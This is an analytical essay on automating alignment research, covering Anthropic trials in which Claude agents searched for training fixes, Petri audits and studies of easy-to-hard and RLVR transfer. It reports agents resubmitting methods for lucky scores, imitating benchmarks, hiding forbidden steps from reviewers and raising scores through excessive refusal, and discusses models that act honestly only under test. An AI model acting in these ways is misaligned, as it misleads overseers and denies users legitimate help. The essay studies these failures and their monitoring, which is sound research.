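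**Behavioural audits.** Petri is an automated auditing tool. Its auditor invents a new scenario for each conversation, and a judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The audits are meant to catch methods that work on benchmark questions but not in a new conversation.

Claude models thus did the research, approved the code and graded the audits. A blind spot that they share could affect all three.

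### How well the methods worked

The best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were optimising:

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it believes to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
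| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the content | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
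| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

On the held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to pick one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it on a larger model. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, though the largest had only about 14 billion parameters.

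The Petri audits are a better test of the chosen methods because nobody used Petri to select them. Behaviour improved for almost every failure and conversation length, but by very different amounts. In three-turn conversations, the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the best possible score of 1. The deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only about 28% of the way. The two fixes had looked about equally good on the benchmarks, where the deception method closed 82% of the gap.

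The last part of the search may also have improved behaviour very little. A middling method for deception scored 5.4 in the audit, no worse than the winner. For prompt injection, a middling method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues consider this an open question because they audited only four methods for each failure.

Using several benchmarks was important because a method can pass one held-out test and fail in other settings. When a team optimised a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one, but it closed 2.0% on a third and widened the gap by 11.9% on a fourth. The held-out result alone would have made the method look like a general fix.

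The capability check passed some methods with sizeable losses. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The winning method for reward hacking also lost 10 points in mathematics. Because the tests are small, a drop generally has to exceed about 11 to 13 points before the check rejects a method. In the summary of the web version, Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, which is more accurate than the claim that they preserve it.

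### Larger models and a version of Claude

In further runs, 12 agents worked for a week on ten safety problems at once, using models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The scores came from Petri. The agents could improve their scores most easily by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had expected this and added a check for it. On the smaller model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. Another method scored 48.0 but failed because it made the model refuse too readily. Excessive refusal was among the reasons for 69 of the 73 rejections.

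In the experiment closest to a developer's real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. It had about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

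That comparison favours the agent, because production training has to deal with much more than ten failures. The agent also optimised the Petri score that the researchers used to judge the result, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The experiment is meant to represent a weaker model aligning its stronger successor, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

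### Thirty ideas from human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method under the same rules as the agents. Chen and colleagues then carried out and scored each idea.

The ideas covered seven failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all of them. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Model use costs about $4 an hour per agent, so running a five-agent team for 6.4 hours costs about $128, excluding computing power for training. A human idea that took eight hours cost up to $1,200.

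The people had only one attempt and couldn't revise their methods after seeing a score. The scoring rule makes first attempts difficult because the total is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. If people had been able to see which benchmark hadn't improved, as the agents could, they might have been able to fix their methods. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better.

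How far the agents outperformed humans depends on which human result is used for comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the best result of a long search with a typical first attempt. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea. The two methods were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

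Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents. In 30 runs, each team began with one researcher's idea and was free to abandon it. These teams did about as well as 30 others that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

This conclusion is reasonable for the choice of a starting idea, but people had guided all the teams in other ways, by choosing the benchmarks and writing most of the literature that the agents relied on. For example, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. When the researchers repeated that search without internet access, the team with a literature survey reached 29.4% and the team without one reached 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

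### Attempts to cheat

After the runs, a monitor looked for cheating in the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each transcript piece by piece for suspicious behaviour, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the ones it flagged. They found cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Agents used training data that imitated a benchmark in ten attempts and tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer in eight. Some attempts fell into more than one group. One lucky resubmission ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, but none of the winning methods came from a detected attempt.

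The code monitors were poorly suited to catching the resubmissions, because a program that breaks no rules still breaks none when it is resubmitted. Catching them requires reviewing the agent's whole record and its reasons. This worked partly because the agents tended to write down what they were doing. The 2.4% figure includes only detected attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

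### Whether benchmarked research is safer to automate

Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where flawed human judgement lets an agent's errors through. Chen and colleagues argue that research on measurable alignment failures is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

This is largely right about the search itself. The score doesn't depend on whether an agent understands why its method works or how persuasively it writes about it, and a bad idea usually wastes only half an hour of computing. By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to choose their own measures, and the experts rejected the agents' papers largely because of such choices.

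But people have to decide beforehand what to measure. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that its labels were accurate and that it tested the intended behaviour. Some of the benchmarks also rely on an AI judge to grade answers, so they are not fully "objective". If a judge grades vague answers as honest, the agents will find methods that make models give vague answers.

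Someone also has to judge what a better score means for a model that people will use. Bowkis and colleagues list this among the judgements people are likely to get systematically wrong. The deception benchmarks, for instance, test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can also lie because it was told to, and that a fix for one kind of lying may not work for the other. Scheming is different from both, because a scheming model would have a reason to be honest throughout the test.

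After agents have tried 150 ways to raise a benchmark score, the score is weaker evidence about the model, so the developer needs a test that nobody has optimised for. The claim that benchmarked work is safer to automate is therefore strongest when developers use the agents to find promising methods, and much weaker when they use the improved scores to argue that a model is safe to deploy.

### What the benchmarks leave out

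Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Rare failures are also easy to miss. The benchmarks in this trial have around 200 test examples on average. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations, a benchmark with 200 examples has about an 82% chance of missing it. Over a million conversations, the same model would misbehave about 1,000 times.

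Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. Agents can't try hundreds of fixes for these in a weekend, because each test takes too long. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities. They also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might undergo.

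A method that fixes one failure can also make another worse, and in the main runs it would not have lost points for this because each team's scores covered only one failure. The joint runs showed little conflict among the ten problems they scored. Extra checks in those runs caught excessive refusal and, on the larger model, worse performance in mathematics, but damage to anything the runs didn't measure would have gone unnoticed.

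The research agents are unlikely to notice what the benchmarks leave out, since they are not rewarded for finding new failures. A Petri auditor looks for the behaviour that its instructions describe. The check for excessive refusal worked because the researchers had thought of the problem in advance. Users would probably notice if a model refused harmless requests, but they would find it harder to recognise a rare or well-hidden failure. Searching transcripts for misbehaviour can help, but when Anthropic investigated security incidents, its first automated scan missed a set of relevant transcripts, one of which contained a further incident.

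Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict new failures from those seen in earlier generations of AI. They also suggest a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a benchmark that agents could optimise, though someone would still have to discover the failure first.

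## Training on checkable research tasks and relying on generalization

In both of Anthropic's trials, agents did research that a program could score, but an overall safety assessment can't be scored that way. Developers could still train agents on research tasks that a program can score and rely on what they learn carrying over to tasks that nobody can judge reliably. The agents would have to retain research skills, such as noticing that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion. They would also have to remain honest, because an agent that admits its failures when a program would catch them might hide them when they would go undetected.

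### Predicting honesty tests in order to design them

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the "true task", which the developer cares about, from the training proxy, an easier task used in its place during training. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

The proxy is easy to score. An agent could read about a model and a test, then predict how often the model will answer honestly on the test. A script could run the test and compare the result with the prediction. A developer could repeat this thousands of times without a human judge. To predict well, the agent may have to learn what makes models lie, which should help it design a better test.

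But suppose a model recognises every existing honesty test and tells the truth only during those tests. Training will reward an agent for correctly predicting a perfect score, even if the agent has learned nothing about the lies the model tells elsewhere. This kind of proxy is therefore no better than the honesty tests it is based on.

Strictly, three claims have to hold:

1. Agents that do better on the proxy reliably do better on the true task.
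2. This link survives the move from training to real use.
3. The agent's performance also survives the move.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the first claim. They think developers can handle the other two, for instance by continuing to train the agent on data from its real work (online learning). Online learning helps most clearly with the third claim, since new honesty tests keep producing results for the agent to predict. It helps less with the second, because accurate predictions about newer models don't show that the agent can still design good tests for them.

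Nobody can test the first claim directly, because that would mean grading the true task.

### How far people expect skills to carry over

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the most optimistic about generalization. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that reinforcement learning is following the same path as pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and predicted other kinds poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and picked up abilities nobody had specifically taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is spreading to many other tasks, so Amodei expects it to generalize too.

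Patel suggested that anyone who emphasizes verification so much must doubt that models generalize. Amodei answered that models already generalize substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He still has a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. In the bad case he describes, AI systems master all the tasks that can be checked but only some of those that can't.

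*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a response on the forum LessWrong, mostly agrees with Amodei but says that skills work "albeit less well" outside the training distribution. A somewhat worse performance may be acceptable in a chatbot, but whether it is acceptable in a safety assessment depends on what goes wrong and whether anyone can tell.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this kind of generalization will reach the tasks they worry about. Models write well, but people can judge writing, so developers can train for it directly with human feedback or the model's own critiques. Bowkis and colleagues think such training explains the good writing better than transfer from mathematics and code does. Commercial models get both kinds of training, so using one won't show which kind made it write well.

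Leike's plan relies on less generalization than Amodei's, because he would collect training data from alignment researchers doing the actual task. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests that developers could make training examples specifically for research taste if it turns out to be the bottleneck. He also reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed his team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. This shows that the models can propose ideas that experts like, which is easier than knowing which ideas are right.

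Carlsmith describes an extreme version, in which an AI system learns to imitate a top researcher called Bob so well that people trust it to act like Bob even where they can't check the work. That would be a quick way to get an alignment MVP. He is very unsure whether imitation can achieve this without access to Bob's thoughts, or with the amount of work Bob has produced. Alignment is a young field, with few experts and few examples of good research to copy.

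Pfau expects agents to develop a research taste that people can't follow. This would also make transfer harder to test. If an agent chooses an experiment that every expert considers pointless, the experts' disagreement alone doesn't show whether the agent's judgement has failed to transfer or has become better than theirs.

Carlsmith proposes to address such disputes by studying generalization experimentally. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, then use the result as evidence about level 3. Automated researchers could run enormous numbers of these experiments and look for patterns that predict how a model will behave.

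The inference assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 is like the step from level 1 to level 2. It also assumes that the model isn't scheming, since a scheming model could work honestly at the levels people can check but not at the others.

Carlsmith also warns that training on clear metrics may produce general skills only in systems much more powerful than an alignment MVP needs to be, and that those systems may be more likely to scheme. Bad habits can also generalize. He cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which language models trained to write insecure code became notably misaligned. If a scoring program accidentally rewards cheating, the agent may therefore learn to misbehave in other settings too.

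### Easy-to-hard experiments

In 2024 two groups tested whether a model trained only on easy questions can answer hard ones. The training labels were correct, unlike those from the weak supervisors in Burns and colleagues' study, which were partly wrong. Their setup is arguably closer to alignment research, where people can judge some work well and other work badly.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

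SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The three scores are for a model trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions and one with no training on the task, all on the same hard test. If the untrained model scores 50%, the model trained on easy questions 58% and the one trained on hard questions 60%, then SGR = (58 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.8.

SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues used four question sets covering school science, high school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and "training" sometimes meant only putting ten solved examples in the prompt.

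Training on easy data sometimes worked better than training on hard data, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more errors. People who have or are studying for a physics PhD get up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong.

Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. This would explain why so few examples are enough, but it would also limit the method, since easy examples can't draw out a skill the model never acquired. Their results also show signs that performance may start to fall when the gap in difficulty between training and test examples is large enough.

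In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write and judge solutions to competition mathematics problems, which were rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. The models learned from levels 1 to 3, while levels 4 and 5 stood in for problems too hard for humans to supervise. The test had 500 problems from all five levels.

A 34-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions to the easy problems scored 32.2%, compared with 35.4% for one trained on solutions from every difficulty level. Sun and colleagues then trained an evaluator on the easy problems to judge both individual steps and final answers. When the evaluator ranked 1,024 attempts at each problem, accuracy rose to 52.5%. A majority vote among 256 attempts, without the evaluator, reached at most 46.0%, though some of the gap between the two methods may come from the difference in the number of attempts.

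The evaluator was also used to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and that model scored 34.0%. The same model scored at most 31.4% when it was instead trained to imitate solutions at every difficulty level. Supervision on easy problems was therefore more useful for training an evaluator than for training a solver.

In automated research, a developer could train an AI reviewer on papers that people can check, then use it on papers they can't. This should work best for errors that look alike in easy and hard problems, such as a false step in algebra. Other judgments, such as whether a test on a small model provides evidence about a much more capable one, may have no easy version to train on.

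### What verifiable rewards do for open-ended work

Later studies looked at transfer between different kinds of task. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model receives a reward when a program confirms its answer, usually in mathematics or code. Whether this training also improves work on tasks without a right answer is a smaller version of the question of whether training on checkable research tasks generalizes to research that is hard to check.

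In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to reason before answering ordinary requests, with a reward model scoring the replies. They compared these models with reasoning models that others had trained mainly on mathematics. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average on three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark. This is a clear negative result, but the comparison was not controlled, because the two groups of models differed in training data as well as in reward.

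They also made a fairer comparison, in which models trained to reason first scored 3 to 8 points higher on two of the chat benchmarks than matching models trained to answer directly. Leike's guess was that his team's fuzzy tasks don't benefit from reasoning, but this result shows that reasoning can help with at least some fuzzy tasks. The tasks in this comparison were easy to supervise, though.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training algorithm. They varied only the sources of the prompts and the reward. A verifier compared the final answer with a known one, while a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole reply. Another AI system judged the replies on the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

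| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

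Some of the results support Amodei. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the code score by 24 points and the chat score from 4.3 to 29.9, so skills carried over to tasks without checkable answers. But the chat score was still less than half of what chat training achieved. Checkable questions from many subjects, mostly scientific and technical, added only about five points. An existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3.

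This is weak evidence about the largest models. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters, which is still small. Their models also gave single replies without extended reasoning, whereas research agents work for hours or days. Amodei is talking about a far wider range of training tasks than mathematics and web questions.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the chat replies, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 8.9 and the one trained on chat scored 21.9. The chat-trained model still led, but by 13 points instead of 31.

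More fundamentally, the reward model and the judge both measure something close to what people like, which is roughly the goal for chat. On a hard-to-supervise task, however, training with a reward model would teach the agent people's systematic errors. The method that did best in this experiment is therefore unavailable for the tasks that matter most here, and training with the verifier leaves out much of what makes the work good.

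The order of training mattered too. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on mathematics with a verifier, its chat score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its mathematics score rose slightly. When the second stage used questions from many subjects instead, the chat score hardly changed. If a laboratory taught an agent research judgement and then trained it heavily on scored experiments, the agent could lose some of that judgement even as every metric the laboratory tracked improved.

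Another option is to make open-ended tasks checkable by turning them into multiple-choice questions, as *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes. A program can then check the model's choice. For research, an agent might have to choose the sounder of two experimental designs. This would make scoring easier, but someone would still have to know which design is sounder.

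It is not entirely clear what models learn even on the checkable tasks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts that the training works in verifiable domains, but argues that people should treat gains in "reasoning" as provisional until experiments include better controls. If an agent's higher score on a proxy comes partly from something other than better reasoning, there is less improvement in reasoning to transfer to tasks that are hard to check.

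### Testing transfer on research

None of these experiments measured research judgement. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing training proxies on research finished after a model's training data ends. They would include weaker models with earlier cutoffs, because more research has been finished since those cutoffs.

For the honesty example, such a test might use three copies of one model. The first trains on predicting the results of honesty tests, the second trains on predicting the results of capability benchmarks, and the third gets no extra training. All three then read early notes from honesty projects that people later finished, and predict which of the planned experiments would expose a dishonest model. If the first copy does no better than the second, the apparent similarity between the proxy and the true task was misleading.

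This would take a lot of finished research. Suppose the first copy answers 70% of the questions correctly and the second 60%. If they answer different questions, each needs about 350 to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both copies the same questions would usually reduce the number needed. More questions would be available for an older model, but its skills might transfer differently from those of the model a laboratory wants to use.

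Developers could create a version of Carlsmith's three levels using tasks that only experts can judge. Level 1 would be research that non-experts can check, level 2 research that only experts can check, and level 3 research that nobody can check. Developers would train an agent using only non-experts' judgements of its level 1 work, and experts would then grade its level 2 work.

A failure at level 2 would be a strong reason not to trust the agent at level 3, but a success would be weaker evidence in its favor, since the experts might share a blind spot with the agent. Testing on finished research has a similar flaw, because the "right answer" is whatever the original researchers concluded. Still, either test would measure something much closer to research judgement than a chat benchmark does.

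### Using oversight to spot-check transfer

Oversight and generalization can also be used together. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer with a good oversight method wouldn't strictly need a proxy, because it could train the agent on the method's evaluations. But it may be more efficient to train on the proxy and use oversight only to check whether the skill has transferred.

Spot-checking research instead of judging every training episode could save a lot of money. Leike estimated that RLHF took around 300,000 training episodes. If a panel of experts assisted by AI debaters charged $500 to judge one piece of research, judging every episode would cost $150 million, while 300 spot checks would cost $150,000.

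If the developer picks those 300 pieces at random and the panel finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the panel catches every serious error. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 1.7%. The spot checks set no limit on any kind of error that the panel never catches.

Spot checks do have one advantage over training on the panel's verdicts, which is that the agent has had less opportunity to learn which flaws the panel misses. The developer loses some of this advantage if it tries dozens of proxies and keeps the one whose agent does best in the checks, because that agent's score will be partly luck. The developer would then need a fresh set of checks for the final agent.

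An expert panel can confirm that an agent was right to report a missing baseline, but the panel may be no better than the agent at deciding whether a hundred tests together show that the next model isn't scheming. For that decision, the developer would have to rely mostly on how well the agent's judgement had transferred between easier tasks.
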